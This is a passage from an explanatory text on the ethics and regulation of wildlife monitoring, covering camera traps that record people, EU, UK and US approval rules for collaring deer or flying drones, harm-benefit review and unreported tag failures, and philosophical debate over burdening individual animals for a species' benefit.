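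Camera traps also collect data on people, usually without their consent. In *Human Bycatch*, Sandbrook, Luque-Lora and Adams (2018) surveyed researchers who had published camera-trap studies, asking each about their most recent project. They contacted 973 people and received 235 responses, covering projects in 65 countries.

| What researchers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Cameras photographed at least one person | 90.1% |
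| The project set out to photograph people | 8.1% |
| Pictures showed someone apparently breaking the law | 50.7% |
| Pictures showed something the person might have wanted kept private | 34.1% |
| The project used pictures of illegal activity | 44.3% |
| The project had a procedure in advance for pictures of people | 26.6% |
| Someone interfered with at least one camera | 76.1% |

In most projects, fewer than one picture in ten showed a person, but 3.1% of projects had people in more than half their pictures. Researchers who had dealt with the problem may have been more likely to answer the survey. Even so, it is clearly common for wildlife cameras to photograph people. The figures on law-breaking are less certain because the researchers judged for themselves what was illegal.

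Far more projects used pictures of apparent offences than had set out to photograph people. A team with such pictures may be tempted to pass them to rangers or the police. Some respondents thought this helped conservation by showing where illegal activity was concentrated. But Sandbrook and colleagues warn that where courts are weak or arbitrary, the authorities may not use the pictures fairly. A study of tigers and people in a national park in Sumatra counted both armed poachers and people gathering forest products as "illegal human presence".

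Cameras can also frighten people who have done nothing wrong. One woman complained to a research team because she thought the researchers were photographing children to steal them later. In another project, ranchers called neighbours who had cooperated with the researchers "traitors". In Nepal, residents feared what would happen if cameras photographed them collecting firewood or fodder. Another study found that this fear was a major reason for vandalism.

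Two-thirds of the respondents thought people had interfered with their cameras out of concern about how the images might be used. More than half thought people wanted to sell or reuse the equipment. These are the respondents' guesses, since Sandbrook and colleagues did not survey the people photographed. The team also searched camera-trap papers and found relevant mentions of theft in 83 and of privacy in only two.

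### Local communities and responsible use

Sandbrook, Clark and colleagues, in *Principles for the socially responsible use of conservation monitoring technology and data*, propose seven principles for devices that can record people. Users should:

- recognise that the technology can affect people
- use it only where it is necessary and proportionate
- assess all its possible effects on people
- involve the people affected and seek their consent
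- be open and accountable
- respect people's rights and vulnerabilities
- protect the data

A use of monitoring technology is necessary if no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose, and proportionate if the benefits justify the intrusion. A team counting deer, for example, may be able to point its cameras away from a footpath. Sandbrook and colleagues think that saturating a protected area with cameras or microphones would be proportionate only in extreme circumstances. They also want a new assessment whenever someone puts the data to a new use, such as giving a deer survey's pictures of people to the police. A team could avoid much of this problem by deleting pictures of people. Parks Canada has procedures for deleting images immediately after classifying them, and the database eMammal doesn't save images of people.

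An assessment should consider who is harmed as well as how many. Sandbrook and colleagues mention unpublished evidence from India that camera traps can harm women more than men. People whom conservationists evicted from their land may have good reason to distrust cameras there. Conservation staff can also find it distressing to carry tracking devices at work.

Consent is difficult to obtain when nobody knows who will walk past a camera or who can speak for a community. The principles allow exceptions such as law enforcement, since poachers are unlikely to agree to being filmed. These exceptions don't clearly cover cases where a camera installed for wildlife accidentally photographs a suspected offender. A team can reduce this uncertainty by deciding what it will do with such pictures, and telling local people, before it installs the cameras.

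Telling local people about a monitoring project may not be enough to prevent interference. In the 2018 survey, 59% of respondents had done so, but their projects had no less interference than others. Telling people may still have helped, because teams may have been more likely to do it where they already expected trouble.

Involving people in the research may work better. In Pangnirtung, in the Canadian Arctic, an Inuit community worried that tags and receivers would scare away culturally important animals, and researchers suspended their work. Cooke and colleagues report that the study later resumed and helped manage the community's fishery. On Canada's Pacific coast, the Heiltsuk First Nation and a conservation group combined traditional knowledge with camera traps and genetic analysis to learn how grizzly bears use the land. These examples show that cooperation is possible, but neither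 includes a comparison with a project that didn't involve the community.

The principles are provisional. They were drafted at a workshop, and a summary was posted on an online forum for conservation technology, with less than two weeks for comments. The drafters call for tests in real projects and want the people likely to be watched to help develop the principles further.

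## Who approves a monitoring project, and on what test

Suppose a university team wants to know how many deer live in a forest and where they go. It could sedate some deer and fit them with GPS collars, set up a grid of camera traps, or fly a drone with a heat-sensitive camera over the trees. An animal-research regulator or committee decides what the team may do to the deer. A wildlife agency decides whether the team may catch or disturb a protected species, and landowners and aviation authorities control access to the land and airspace. The collar study may need approval from several of these bodies, while the camera grid may need only the landowner's permission.

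### The needle threshold

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) sets the rules for research on live vertebrates and on cephalopods such as octopuses. It regulates "procedures", meaning any use of an animal for science or education that may cause pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm at least equal to that caused by inserting a needle in line with good veterinary practice. A use can be a procedure even if nobody touches the animal. Anaesthesia doesn't exempt a study, even if it removes all the pain. Researchers may carry out procedures only as part of a project that the authorities have evaluated and then authorised.

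The UK's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 uses the same threshold. The main guidance for fieldwork is the Animals in Science Regulation Unit's *Working with animals taken from the wild* (2016). The unit planned to review this advice after about two years, but the Home Office's *Animal research* page still listed it in March 2026. The project needs a licence, and so does each person who carries out a procedure. Inspectors typically want 72 hours' notice of fieldwork so they can attend.

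Both systems normally bar procedures on animals taken from the wild. A team can get an exemption by showing that it could not answer its question using animals bred for research, which is easy for a study of where wild deer go. The European Union directive is stricter about endangered species. To tag wild otters, for example, a team would need a purpose such as preserving the species or preventing disease, because basic research would not qualify.

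The British Act covers only scientific and educational work. If a wildlife agency collars deer only to manage or control them, it doesn't need a licence under the Act, although the collar burdens the deer as much as a research collar would. A Judas goat's collar would also fall outside the Act if its only purpose was to help shooters find the herd.

### When a collar counts as marking

The directive also exempts practices whose main purpose is to identify an animal. The British exemption is narrower and applies only if the marking causes no lasting harm and no more than momentary pain or distress. The Animals in Science Regulation Unit takes "momentary" to mean seconds rather than minutes. Researchers don't need a licence under the Act to hold a red deer in a handling crate and fit a light coloured collar with a breakaway section, because the collar only lets them recognise the deer from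 a distance.

The unit doesn't usually regard a GPS collar as a means of identification, because its purpose is to record where the animal goes, so the ordinary needle test applies. The collar probably needs a licence if the team has to sedate the animal, if similar collars have caused harm, or if the collar cannot come off. Elsewhere in Europe the answer may be less clear. A consensus statement published by Norecopa, Norway's platform for the three Rs, calls the definition of "marking" a crucial point, since some identification devices also track the animal. For both research and management, it recommends asking whether a collar is the least invasive method available.

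Sedating an animal to mark it brings the work under the Act, so a team could be tempted to leave out the sedative. The unit warns against withholding anaesthesia for this reason. Doing so can also harm the research, since a microchip inserted into a small animal that is awake and struggling is more likely to fall out.

Marking that needs no licence under the 1986 Act may still come under other laws. According to Natural England's *Clarifying the facts* (2024), the Animal Welfare Act 2006 protects hedgehogs that people have caught and tagged, and the agency's licences require compliance with it. Natural England thinks tagging is unlikely to harm a hedgehog's welfare if the team follows best practice, but a team that causes suffering could commit an offence. The 2006 Act applies on land and inland waters in England and Wales but not at sea (Natural England, 2019).

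### Cameras, drones and disturbance

An ordinary camera grid causes animals less harm than a hypodermic needle would, so it falls below the threshold for a licence under the 1986 Act. In one of the British unit's examples, researchers briefly restrain red squirrels to microchip them, then use a chip scanner or camera trap to record which ones visit a nest. Neither the microchipping nor the monitoring needs a licence under the Act, but catching the squirrels may need one under wildlife law. A team that only photographs deer from a trail may need only the landowner's consent, though data-protection law can apply if people walk past.

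The directive's definition could cover a drone flight, because distress counts even without physical contact. But it is hard to compare several minutes of fear with the prick of a needle. Researchers may also judge the flight by whether the animals run away. Most of the Minnesota flights would have looked harmless by that test, including some that made a bear's heart race.

Aviation rules are easier to apply. The EU, the UK and the United States all generally limit small drones to about 120 metres above the ground and require the pilot to keep them in sight. These rules mainly protect people and other aircraft, so a legal flight can still scatter a colony of terns. Wildlife law prohibits some of this disturbance. In Britain, for instance, a team needs a licence to disturb certain rare birds at the nest, whatever equipment it uses.

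### Field studies in the United States

Under the US Animal Welfare Act, a committee at each research institution reviews work on the animals the Act covers. The regulations exempt a "field study", defined as a study of free-living wild animals in their natural habitat. A study loses the exemption if it involves an invasive procedure, harms the animals or materially alters their behaviour.

A camera grid normally qualifies for the exemption, but a study that sedates deer to collar them does not. A drone survey qualifies only if it doesn't change the animals' behavior much, which the team has to predict before flying. The Act doesn't cover fish, reptiles or amphibians, but major federal science funders require committee review for research on any live vertebrate, with some allowance for studies that only observe animals.

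Species permits are separate from a university committee's approval. Capturing or harassing an animal listed under the Endangered Species Act requires a federal permit, and so does research that may disturb whales or seals. States usually control the capture of other wildlife, including most deer. Payne and colleagues describe a University of California team that tagged young elephant seals. Its university committee approved the handling, and the National Marine Fisheries Service issued a permit.

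| Proposal | EU and UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| GPS collars on sedated deer | Animal-research authorisation, plus any wildlife licence for capture | Committee review and usually a state permit; a federal permit for listed species |
| Unbaited camera grid | Usually land permission only | Usually land permission only |
| Drone survey | Flight rules; animal-research authorisation if distress may reach the threshold; a wildlife licence if it may disturb protected species | Flight rules; committee review if it may harm animals or materially alter their behaviour; a federal permit if it may harass protected species |

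Many British institutions go further than the law requires by having their animal welfare and ethical review body consider every animal study, including those below the threshold. This is probably the only animal-ethics review that a camera grid would get.

### How a committee weighs harm against benefit

The collar study has to pass a harm–benefit test in the EU and the UK. Under the directive's preamble, people independent of the study should impartially weigh the likely harm to the animals against the expected benefits. In Britain, an institution's review body advises on the application, and Home Office inspectors judge whether the likely benefits can justify the likely harms. US regulations require the committee to check that researchers have considered alternatives to painful procedures, but they don't set out a formal harm–benefit test.

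The reviewers assess how much each animal will suffer and for how long, how many animals the team will use, how likely the study is to produce something useful, and whether a gentler method would do. These factors have no common unit, so the reviewers must finally make a judgement, and the process doesn't settle whether that judgement is morally sound. The European Union directive also sets an upper limit by prohibiting procedures that cause severe suffering which is likely to last and which nobody can relieve, unless a government invokes a special safeguard clause.

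EU reviewers class the severity of each procedure as mild, moderate, severe or "non-recovery", meaning the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic. The directive lists external tracking devices as an example of a mild procedure if they cause only minor impairment or minor interference with normal behaviour. But reviewers often don't know whether a particular tag will meet that condition.

Earlier deployments may not show how often a tag injures animals, because researchers mostly learn about the animals they see again. Suppose a previous team collared 20 deer and recaptured 15, one of them with a neck wound. The injury rate among the recaptured deer is about 7%, but the rate for all 20 could be as low as 5%, if the missing five were unharmed, or as high as 30%, if the collar injured all five. The Animals in Science Regulation Unit warns that in some tracking studies too many animals disappear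 for anyone to draw a firm conclusion about harm.

**Duration.** Under the directive, a procedure ends when nobody will make further observations for it. A deer whose collar has stopped working may carry it for years after that. British applicants therefore have to say whether animals will still be wearing devices at the end, and what effect they expect the devices to have.

British law also requires a team to have an animal killed at the end of the procedures if it is suffering because of them. A vet can do this in a laboratory, but a field team may be unable to find the animal. Under the guidance, officials could refuse a project if the team can't detect or control the harm.

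Convention can determine even when a study ends. In the unit's example, a seabird project's past data showed that birds sometimes missed one season but never returned after missing two. The team therefore counts a bird as dead or lost after the second missed season and reports its use that year.

**Numbers.** A team has to catch more animals than it needs data from:

**animals to catch = usable records needed ÷ (share that keep the tag × share of tags that work × share of data recovered)**

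Suppose the deer team needs 20 good records, and expects 90% of the deer to keep their collars, 80% of the collars to work and 75% of the data to reach it. That gives a success rate of 54%, so the team should plan to catch about 37 deer. If each capture carries a 2% risk of death, there is about a 53% chance that at least one deer will die. A committee that based its estimate on 20 deer instead of 37 would underestimate the harm.

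Barrett and colleagues recommend making this kind of estimate before a project starts, and name the Biotelemetry Event Tree as a method. Reliable figures for it are hard to find because few teams publish their failures. The count may also leave out other species caught in the traps. Another team working in the same forest might unknowingly catch and use the same deer again.

Even good data are useful only if they answer the research question, so reviewers have to judge how likely that is. They can ask how the team chose its sample size and which manager wants the results, but they can't know in advance whether a harsh winter will make the data useless for the planned comparison. Data from many tagged animals are never used in a publication, so the committee has reason to doubt an applicant who treats success as certain.

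**Alternatives.** The directive tells researchers to prefer procedures that use fewer animals, cause less pain and involve species with less capacity to suffer, as long as the results will be satisfactory. The preference about species works poorly in the field, because a study of where lynx go has to follow lynx. The better alternatives are usually existing data or a method that involves no capture. Reviewers who mainly see laboratory proposals may not know that a camera grid could give the same count as capturing animals, so they need advice from someone who knows both methods.

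The expected harm may also depend on where the work happens. The Animals in Science Regulation Unit accepts that carrying out procedures at the capture site can be kinder than taking a wild animal to a laboratory, which also subjects it to transport and captivity.

### From three Rs to five

*Ethical challenges in the age of bio-logging*, an essay on the three Rs, argues that replacement is impossible when a study needs tracking data, which leaves only reduction and refinement. That is true once the team has decided it needs tracking data, but a committee can apply replacement earlier by asking whether the research question requires it. The deer team could count deer with cameras, but would need collars to find out where each one spends the winter.

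Reduction sometimes means approving more than the smallest possible number of animals. If a study needs at least 20 records to answer its question but ends with eight, it has burdened every animal for very little. Sometimes the best way to reduce the number is to buy more reliable collars, so that fewer deer carry ones that fail.

Refinement in the field largely means planning for things to go wrong. The British guidance says a collar that relies on battery power to drop off should normally have a second release mechanism, unless the team can reliably recapture the animal or monitor the battery remotely. Applicants should include the straps and glue when calculating the load as a share of body mass, and they shouldn't use a female's extra weight in pregnancy to justify a heavier tag. Payne and colleagues suggest trying devices on captive animals first and watching for harm throughout the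 study. Moving a tag a few centimetres partway through may prevent an injury, but it can also make earlier and later data harder to compare.

Barrett and colleagues expand the three Rs to five for biologging:

| Principle | What it asks of the deer team |
|---|---|
| Replace | Find out whether the question needs new tags at all |
| Reduce | State the hypothesis and justify the number of deer |
| Refine | Improve the collar, its fit and the team's skill in attaching it |
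| Responsibility | Stay accountable for the deer's welfare throughout the research |
| Reuse | Use and share data so that each tagged deer yields more knowledge |

Reuse overlaps with replacement, which already includes looking for existing data, but it also applies after the study, when the team decides whether others can use its records. Responsibility is vaguer, and an applicant can promise it without changing anything. A committee could make it concrete by asking who will look for a deer whose collar fails to open, and who will pay for the search once the grant ends.

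### Failed devices and unreported deaths

Barrett and colleagues argue that researchers keep making the same mistakes because they seldom report them. Journals increasingly ask for proof of ethical approval, but not for the number of animals that died or tags that produced no data. Only successful studies get published. The next team then copies a published method without learning that it injured animals elsewhere.

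The group writes of biologging researchers in general that "we have injured or lost animals and know of colleagues who have". It doesn't count these cases, and it calls its assessment "nonrepresentative and personal". Seven of its eight members are at the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, which hosts Movebank, so they are well placed to hear of such cases. Their article is good evidence that failures go unreported, but it can't show how often devices fail or animals die.

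Reviews of published papers support part of the charge. The essay on the three Rs cites a 2014 review of marine tagging in which only 14 of 620 publications, or about 2%, reported any information on the device's effects. Payne and colleagues mention a review of 3,400 references on tagged birds, of which 55% contained nothing about possible effects. These figures show that researchers often leave tag effects out of their papers, but those who do may not be concealing a death.

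Barrett and colleagues propose four remedies. The first is a register of biologging experts that lists the species, devices and methods each person has worked with. A team planning its first study of otters could use it to find someone who knows how collars fail on otters, and an ethics committee could use it to find a qualified adviser. The register would be less useful if people left out what had gone wrong in their work.

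The second is to have researchers register each study before it starts and report the outcome afterwards, including failed tags and lost animals. If a team registered 37 collars and reported on 20, others could ask about the missing 17. The model is clinical trials, which US law requires many sponsors to register and report on. Teams with the most to hide would probably not join a voluntary register of wildlife studies.

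The third remedy concerns manufacturers. Barrett and colleagues want common standards for devices, with testing and certification by outside bodies, and ethical approval for any test on a live animal. For now, they treat tags as experimental electronics with no guarantee of working, whatever the seller promises. Certification would raise prices, but a cheap collar is poor value if it fails after a helicopter capture.

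Finally, they call for formal training. Most researchers learn to tag animals informally from experienced colleagues. The courses that regulators require often deal with laboratory mice and rats, so passing one is little evidence that someone can safely net a heron.

Barrett and colleagues concede that the field can't start routinely publishing its failures, or having outsiders audit them, in the short run. Some reporting could begin within institutions. British guidance already suggests that teams tell their review body how many animals they marked, how many they followed or recaptured, how many they lost, and what adverse reactions they saw. The body can use these reports to judge the next proposal, but a team at another university may never hear of them.

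### A checklist for every tag

Payne and colleagues divide their proposed checklist into four parts, and fill in a sample for the young elephant seals in California.

| Part | Items to report | Some entries for the seals |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Scientific and common names; number tagged; devices on each animal; average handling time, weight and length; sex; age class | 32 juveniles of both sexes; two devices each; 125 minutes' handling; 170.6 kg |
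| Device | Type; maker and model; mass, including attachments; share of body mass; dimensions; antenna or light stalk; cross-sectional shape; material; buoyancy; sounds, lights or other signals; sensors; direction it faces | One satellite and one radio tag; 299 g in total; 0.18% of body mass; buoyancy unknown |
| Deployment | Place on the body; whether the tag stores or transmits data; photographs; number deployed and recovered; how it goes on and comes off; handling, drugs and permits; average duration | Glued to the fur of the head and back; 28 of 32 recovered; 229 days |
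| Data | File format; where the data are; where to find calibrations and other details | Not yet published |

Many items, such as shape and buoyancy, are included because earlier studies found that they had effects. Others concern open questions, such as whether a tag's sounds or lights attract predators. If hundreds of studies reported these details, a reviewer could test which features matter without tagging another animal.

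The sample also appears to give the instrument's dimensions in the wrong unit. It lists the length and width as 85 centimetres each, which can't be right for a 299-gram tag on a seal less than two metres long. The unit should almost certainly be millimetres. Anyone who used the figure to calculate drag would get a badly wrong answer, so journals or databases would need to check the entries as well as collect them.

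The checklist only partly addresses Barrett's complaint. It has lines for the number of devices deployed and recovered, but no separate line for deaths, injuries or failed captures. In the seal example, those two numbers don't show what happened to the four animals whose devices the team did not recover. Movebank has fields for tag failures and the cause of an animal's death, and a journal could require researchers to complete those too.

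Neither proposal was mandatory when it was published. *Minimum reporting standards can promote animal welfare and data quality*, by Payne and colleagues, matches many of its items to fields that Movebank already had, which makes reporting easier. For researchers who don't use such a database, it provides a web form that produces a file to attach to an article. The group tentatively plans to revise the checklist and seek its adoption at a workshop during the International Bio-Logging Society's 2027 meeting.

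Payne and colleagues hope that journals and funders will promote the standard, and point out that the *Cell* family of journals introduced a reporting format for research methods in 2016 and later made it mandatory. An ethics committee wouldn't have to wait for journals or funders to act. It could require the completed checklist, with a line added for deaths and injuries, before approving the deer collars.

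## Can benefit to a species justify a burden on one animal?

An ethics committee can follow every rule before it approves the deer collars and still leave open whether anyone may catch a deer for the sake of other deer. When the animals are rare, researchers usually defend the work with some version of this argument:

1. The species is threatened.
2. People need data from tagged animals to protect it.
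3. The burden on each tagged animal is small.
4. No gentler method would provide the data.
5. So researchers may impose the burden.

The first four steps are factual claims, and any of them can be false. A collar that seems light when weighed may press on a running animal with a force many times the collar's weight, and an agency may already know what is killing the animals. Even if all four are true, the conclusion follows only if people may impose a small burden on one animal, without its agreement, to benefit others. The argument leaves out this moral premise.

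Cooke and colleagues write that tagged animals are usually "not better off for it", so a biologist usually cannot defend tagging as a vet defends an injection, by saying that it helps the animal. The biologist has to explain why one deer should bear a burden for the others.

### Ten collars in a herd of 200

Philosophers have written surprisingly little about this problem. Sebo (2021), in *Wild animal ethics*, points out that environmental ethicists mostly study species and ecosystems, while animal ethicists mostly study pets and farm animals, so both have tended to neglect individual wild animals. The two groups' theories still apply to these animals, and a simple case shows where the theories disagree.

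Suppose a threatened herd of 200 deer is shrinking, and an agency wants to collar ten of them to find out why. Each capture carries a 2% risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is 0.2, and the chance that at least one deer will die is about 18%. Suppose also that the data have a 10% chance of leading the agency to save ten deer that would otherwise have died, so the expected number saved is one.

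A utilitarian judges an action by its effect on total welfare and counts every animal's welfare equally. On these figures, the collars save an average of 0.8 more deer than they kill. The utilitarian would subtract the fright of ten captures and the discomfort of ten collars, but would probably still approve unless a camera grid could provide the same information. This verdict depends heavily on the estimates. If the chance of saving ten deer were 1% instead of 10%, the collars would be expected to kill twice as many deer as they saved.

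For a utilitarian, a threat to the species does not matter in itself, so a study of common deer that saved as many animals would be just as good. It also matters whether the rescued deer go on to have lives worth living, which is hard to establish for wild animals. Kaehrle and colleagues reject utilitarianism as too extreme because it justifies any harm, however severe, that is necessary to maximise the net benefit. For example, a utilitarian could approve a study that was certain to kill ten deer if it was also certain to save eleven others and nothing else would save them.

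The total also does not show which deer gain and which lose. One expected life saved lowers each deer's chance of dying by 0.5 percentage points if the benefit is spread evenly over the herd.

| Deer | Added risk from capture | Risk removed by the data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any deer, before the team picks ten at random | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points safer |
| A deer the team leaves alone | None | 0.5% | 0.5 points safer |
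| A deer the team catches | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 points less safe |

Before the team picks which ten deer to collar, the plan improves the odds for every deer in the herd. A defender of the study could therefore say that any deer able to understand the odds would accept them. This is a better defence than citing the total benefit to the herd, but it assumes that the team chooses at random, and most teams take the animals they can catch. It also assumes that the benefit arrives while the same deer are still alive. The same reasoning would also justify a medical study that offered the residents of a small town the same odds, then picked ten of them by lot and sedated them, which few people would allow.

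Many conservationists value a species as more than its members. Hayward, Callen and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing compassionate conservation*, describe a species as a line of descent that has evolved through natural selection, and extinction ends that line permanently. On this view, an expected loss of 0.2 deer hardly matters, because it is only 0.1% of the herd. Which deer the team catches would matter more, since losing a breeding female usually harms a herd more than losing an old male.

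There would be a stronger reason to study the herd if it had only 20 deer, but the same ten captures would put 1% of it at risk. If the deer were common, an ethic based on species would give the agency little reason to collar them.

This ethic does not itself limit how much a single deer may suffer, as long as the population is not harmed. Conservationists usually add animal welfare as a separate concern. Hayward and colleagues accept that welfare has an important place, but only as far as it is consistent with methods that successfully protect native wildlife.

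### Rights, relationships and sovereignty

The philosopher Tom Regan rejected adding up gains and losses across individuals. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that some animals are "subjects-of-a-life", with beliefs, desires, memories and a welfare of their own. He thought normal mammals more than a year old clearly qualify, which would include an adult deer. In his view, each has an equal right to respectful treatment, and nobody may harm one merely because others would gain more than it loses. Discussing safety tests on animals, he argued that people may not transfer a risk to individuals who have not chosen to take it.

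On Regan's view, imposing a 2% risk of death on a deer for the herd's benefit wrongs that deer, even if it is unharmed. The rarity of its species makes no difference, because a species is not the subject of a life and has no rights. Regan still had reasons to protect a declining herd, because people who shoot or run over deer violate the animals' rights or at least endanger their lives. An agency can act against poachers without collaring any deer. The view is less clear about very light burdens. It would be odd to treat a few minutes of unease near a camera as a violation of the same right that forbids killing.

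Clare Palmer's *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010) gives more weight to the relationship between people and the animal. Palmer argues that people have a duty not to harm wild animals but no general duty to help them. A duty to help can arise when people have made animals vulnerable or dependent. People's duty to the herd therefore depends on why it is shrinking. If a new road is killing the deer, people owe the herd some help, which could include collars that show where the deer cross. If the cause is a natural disease, people have no duty to cure it, and harming ten deer to find a cure is harder to justify.

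Even in the case of the road, the argument is awkward because the ten collared deer are among the animals the road has endangered. The agency would be making amends to the herd by further burdening some of the animals that are owed those amends.

Catching the deer also creates duties. Kaehrle and colleagues, building on Palmer's work, argue that organisations acquire special obligations to animals by making them vulnerable or taking on the role of protecting them. Their main concern is information about animals, but the same reasoning applies to collars. A collared deer depends on the team in a way that the other 190 do not. The team owes it a working release mechanism, and help if the collar cuts its skin, whether or not the study succeeds.

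Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, in *Zoopolis* (2011), compare communities of wild animals to sovereign nations. They think wild animals are generally competent to run their own lives and have a right to do so on their own territory. Outsiders may sometimes help, as countries send aid after a disaster, but the help should leave the community able to look after itself rather than under permanent management.

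On this view, what the agency plans to do with the data matters most. Collars are easier to defend if the agency will use the results to restrain people, for instance by moving a road or stopping building on the herd's winter range, than if it wants to decide how many deer there should be and which ones should breed. The agency also has to ask whether it could stop the harmful human activity without first collecting data. The comparison with nations fails on permission, because a government can invite a foreign health agency in or turn it away, but a herd has nobody who can speak for it.

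In practice, these views would often lead to the same decision. All of them favour a camera grid over collars if it would answer the same question, and none supports a study whose results nobody will use. They differ on whether to use collars when collars would work and no gentler method would, which is also where the species-benefit argument is strongest.

### Compassionate conservation and its critics

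Wallach, Bekoff and colleagues (2018) argue in *Summoning compassion to address the challenges of conservation* that conservation should give more weight to individual animals. Their approach, compassionate conservation, has four principles: "first, do no harm"; "individuals matter"; inclusivity (valuing all wildlife, whether common or rare, native or introduced); and peaceful coexistence. They base it on virtue ethics, the theory that we should act as a person of good character would. In their view, a compassionate person would not treat an animal as a mere tool for protecting its species.

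They list "invasive monitoring methods" among the practices that compassion would challenge, alongside culls and breeding animals in zoos. The phrase presumably covers surgery on a wild bear and excludes most camera traps, but it is unclear whether it covers collars. Their case against culling also depends partly on monitoring, because without monitoring data nobody can show that the killing was pointless. They complain that 68% of Australian programmes that culled medium-sized and large wild mammals for conservation monitored neither the species they killed nor the one they meant to help.

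Wallach and colleagues argue that conservationists can often protect individuals and species together. For cases where they can't, Wallach and colleagues offer only what they call "a brief reflection", advising conservationists to endure the sense of responsibility and powerlessness that comes with an impossible choice. This advice covers how a decent person might feel while collaring ten deer, but not whether she should collar them.

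Hayward and colleagues reply that sparing individuals can lead to many more deaths. On Gough Island in the South Atlantic, introduced house mice eat the chicks of the critically endangered Tristan albatross. Wallach told an interviewer that her principles would not allow people to poison the mice, and asked what gave humans the right to decide which animals live. Hayward and colleagues answer that mice already live across a huge range, while the albatross could disappear. They also describe koalas that people moved to French Island, near Melbourne, where the animals multiplied, stripped the trees and starved. In their view, people who do nothing can be responsible for a great deal of suffering.

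These examples mostly concern killing introduced animals, so they don't settle whether tagging is justified. Collars are easier to defend in one way, since most collared deer survive. But collared deer threaten nobody, unlike the mice on Gough Island, which are killing the albatross chicks. Removing the mice also helps the birds directly, while a collar saves no deer until someone acts on the data. The harm of doing nothing counts in favour of the collars only if the study is likely to lead to something useful.

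Other critics want conservation to focus on species and ecosystems and to give equal attention to people who depend on wild resources (Just Conservation, *The fatal flaws of compassionate conservation*, 2019). Wallach's *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation* (2020) replied that objections to the approach express human exceptionalism, the belief that humans have a separate and higher moral status than all other species. That charge doesn't fit the Gough Island dispute very well, because the critics there are choosing between two nonhuman species. It fits collars better, because hardly anyone would accept a plan to catch and track ten members of a small human community without their consent, even to help the community survive.

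Compassion may not rule out collars either. *The Virtue of Compassion in Conservation* argues that conservationists regularly face situations where animals will be harmed whatever anyone does, and that someone may then choose a harmful policy out of compassion. This argument might support the study if the deer would otherwise keep dying for a reason that the collars could reveal. Coghlan and Cardilini, in *A critical review of the compassionate conservation debate*, defend the movement against some recurring criticisms but think it has yet to settle which practices are acceptable.

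### Whether an animal can refuse

With humans, researchers usually deal with the problem of imposing a risk by asking first. *A New Strategy for Animal Research* (2023) defines four possible responses to being studied:

- **Consent** is a voluntary agreement that someone gives after hearing what the research involves.
- **Assent** is a willingness to take part that requires some understanding of what will happen.
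- **Acquiescence** is cooperation without any objection, and requires no such understanding.
- **Dissent** is an objection, which an individual can express in words or by behaviour such as trying to escape.

Pepper and Healey argue in *Interspecies Justice* that to consent is to release someone from a duty, and that animals can't do this mainly because they can't form and communicate intentions about rights and duties, rather than because they don't know the facts. They use a looser definition of assent, under which an animal assents to an activity by willingly affirming it. A wild deer can't consent to a collar and probably can't assent to one, but it can certainly dissent. Pepper and Healey think a competent animal that dissents has a right that people not interfere with it.

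Whether an animal is competent depends on the decision. Pepper and Healey give the example of Esther, a 650-pound pig who lives with people and can decide for herself whether to play, sleep or be groomed. They compare these decisions to a competent patient's refusal of life-saving surgery, which a surgeon must not override on the ground that the operation would be good for the patient.

A deer can judge whether it wants people to hold it down, but it can't know that the study might lead the agency to fence a road. It is therefore competent to refuse the handling, though not to assess the study. A researcher who treats the deer's struggling as an incompetent refusal still needs a reason to override it, and the usual reason is that the treatment will help the individual who refuses. *A New Strategy for Animal Research* gives the example of a parent who overrides a child's objection because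 a study offers a treatment that the child can't get elsewhere. The agency can't give this reason for handling a deer that will be no better off.

Animals' behaviour can also mislead observers about whether they accept being studied. An animal may resist because it is hungry or dislikes a particular researcher, and a frightened prey animal may freeze, which an observer could mistake for acceptance. Alexandra Palmer, in *Can animals volunteer to participate in research?*, describes a disagreement over orphaned orangutans, once kept as pets, that people were trying to return to the forest. Some kept coming back to the release camp, where there was food, and it wasn't clear how much weight to give this "choice". An animal that visits a baited camera may likewise want the bait without accepting the camera.

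Crampton, Frère and Potvin tested a new harness for GPS loggers on a group of Australian magpies in *Australian Magpies Gymnorhina tibicen cooperate to remove tracking devices* (2022). The harness had been strong and durable in earlier tests, but the magpies removed the devices within minutes to hours. Crampton and colleagues believe theirs is the first report of birds removing GPS trackers from each other, and they interpret the behaviour as cooperation and problem-solving.

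It is reasonable to treat the magpies' removal of the harnesses as an objection to them, at least by the birds that wore them. The motives of the birds that helped are less clear, since they may have pecked at the straps out of curiosity. None of the magpies was objecting to the research, which they knew nothing about. Even so, a team that returned with a stronger harness would be overriding an objection it had seen.

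A tag staying on does not show that the animal accepts it. A deer that wears a collar for two years has no way to undo the buckle. Engineers design tags to stay on, and the better they succeed, the less an animal can do to refuse. Camera traps leave animals more choice. The wild dog in Australia that left the trail to avoid a camera was able to refuse with little difficulty.

Some researchers let animals choose whether to take part in their studies. Dogs at Emory University entered a brain scanner unrestrained and could leave whenever they liked. Atmos' *Puzzles, Treats, and Consent?* describes puzzle-box experiments with wild raccoons in California's East Bay. Atmos acknowledges that such methods can't yet answer every question about wildlife. For example, researchers can't use a puzzle box to find out where a herd spends the winter.

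### Who could agree for a wild animal

In *The Ethics of Privacy and Consent in Anthrozoological Investigations*, Szydlowski, Hooper and colleagues (2026) propose three ways to proceed. Researchers could get consent from the animal itself. They could seek proxy consent from someone who understands the animal and has its best interests at heart. Or they could show a clear benefit to the animals and use methods that treat all participants respectfully.

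The paper describes how to seek direct consent from a captive elephant. The researcher speaks while approaching, stops outside the elephant's stable area and waits for her to come over and make contact. In Pepper and Healey's terms, this is assent. It seems a good way to begin watching an elephant, but it doesn't help a team that has to sedate a wild deer.

Proxy consent requires deciding who should be the proxy. Szydlowski and colleagues note that in human medical research, the decision is typically not left to the researchers. Children get the same protection whatever their family circumstances. Pets have owners who can decide for them, but a free-roaming cat may have nobody. A wild deer's most obvious guardian is the wildlife agency, but the agency wants the data. An independent guardian would be better, perhaps a vet who knows deer and has no connection with the project.

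An independent guardian would still have to know whom to represent, so appointing one doesn't avoid the dispute between the individual and the group. A guardian acting for the deer about to be darted should nearly always refuse, because the capture adds more risk to that deer than the data are likely to remove. A guardian acting for the whole herd, before the team picks any deer, could reasonably agree.

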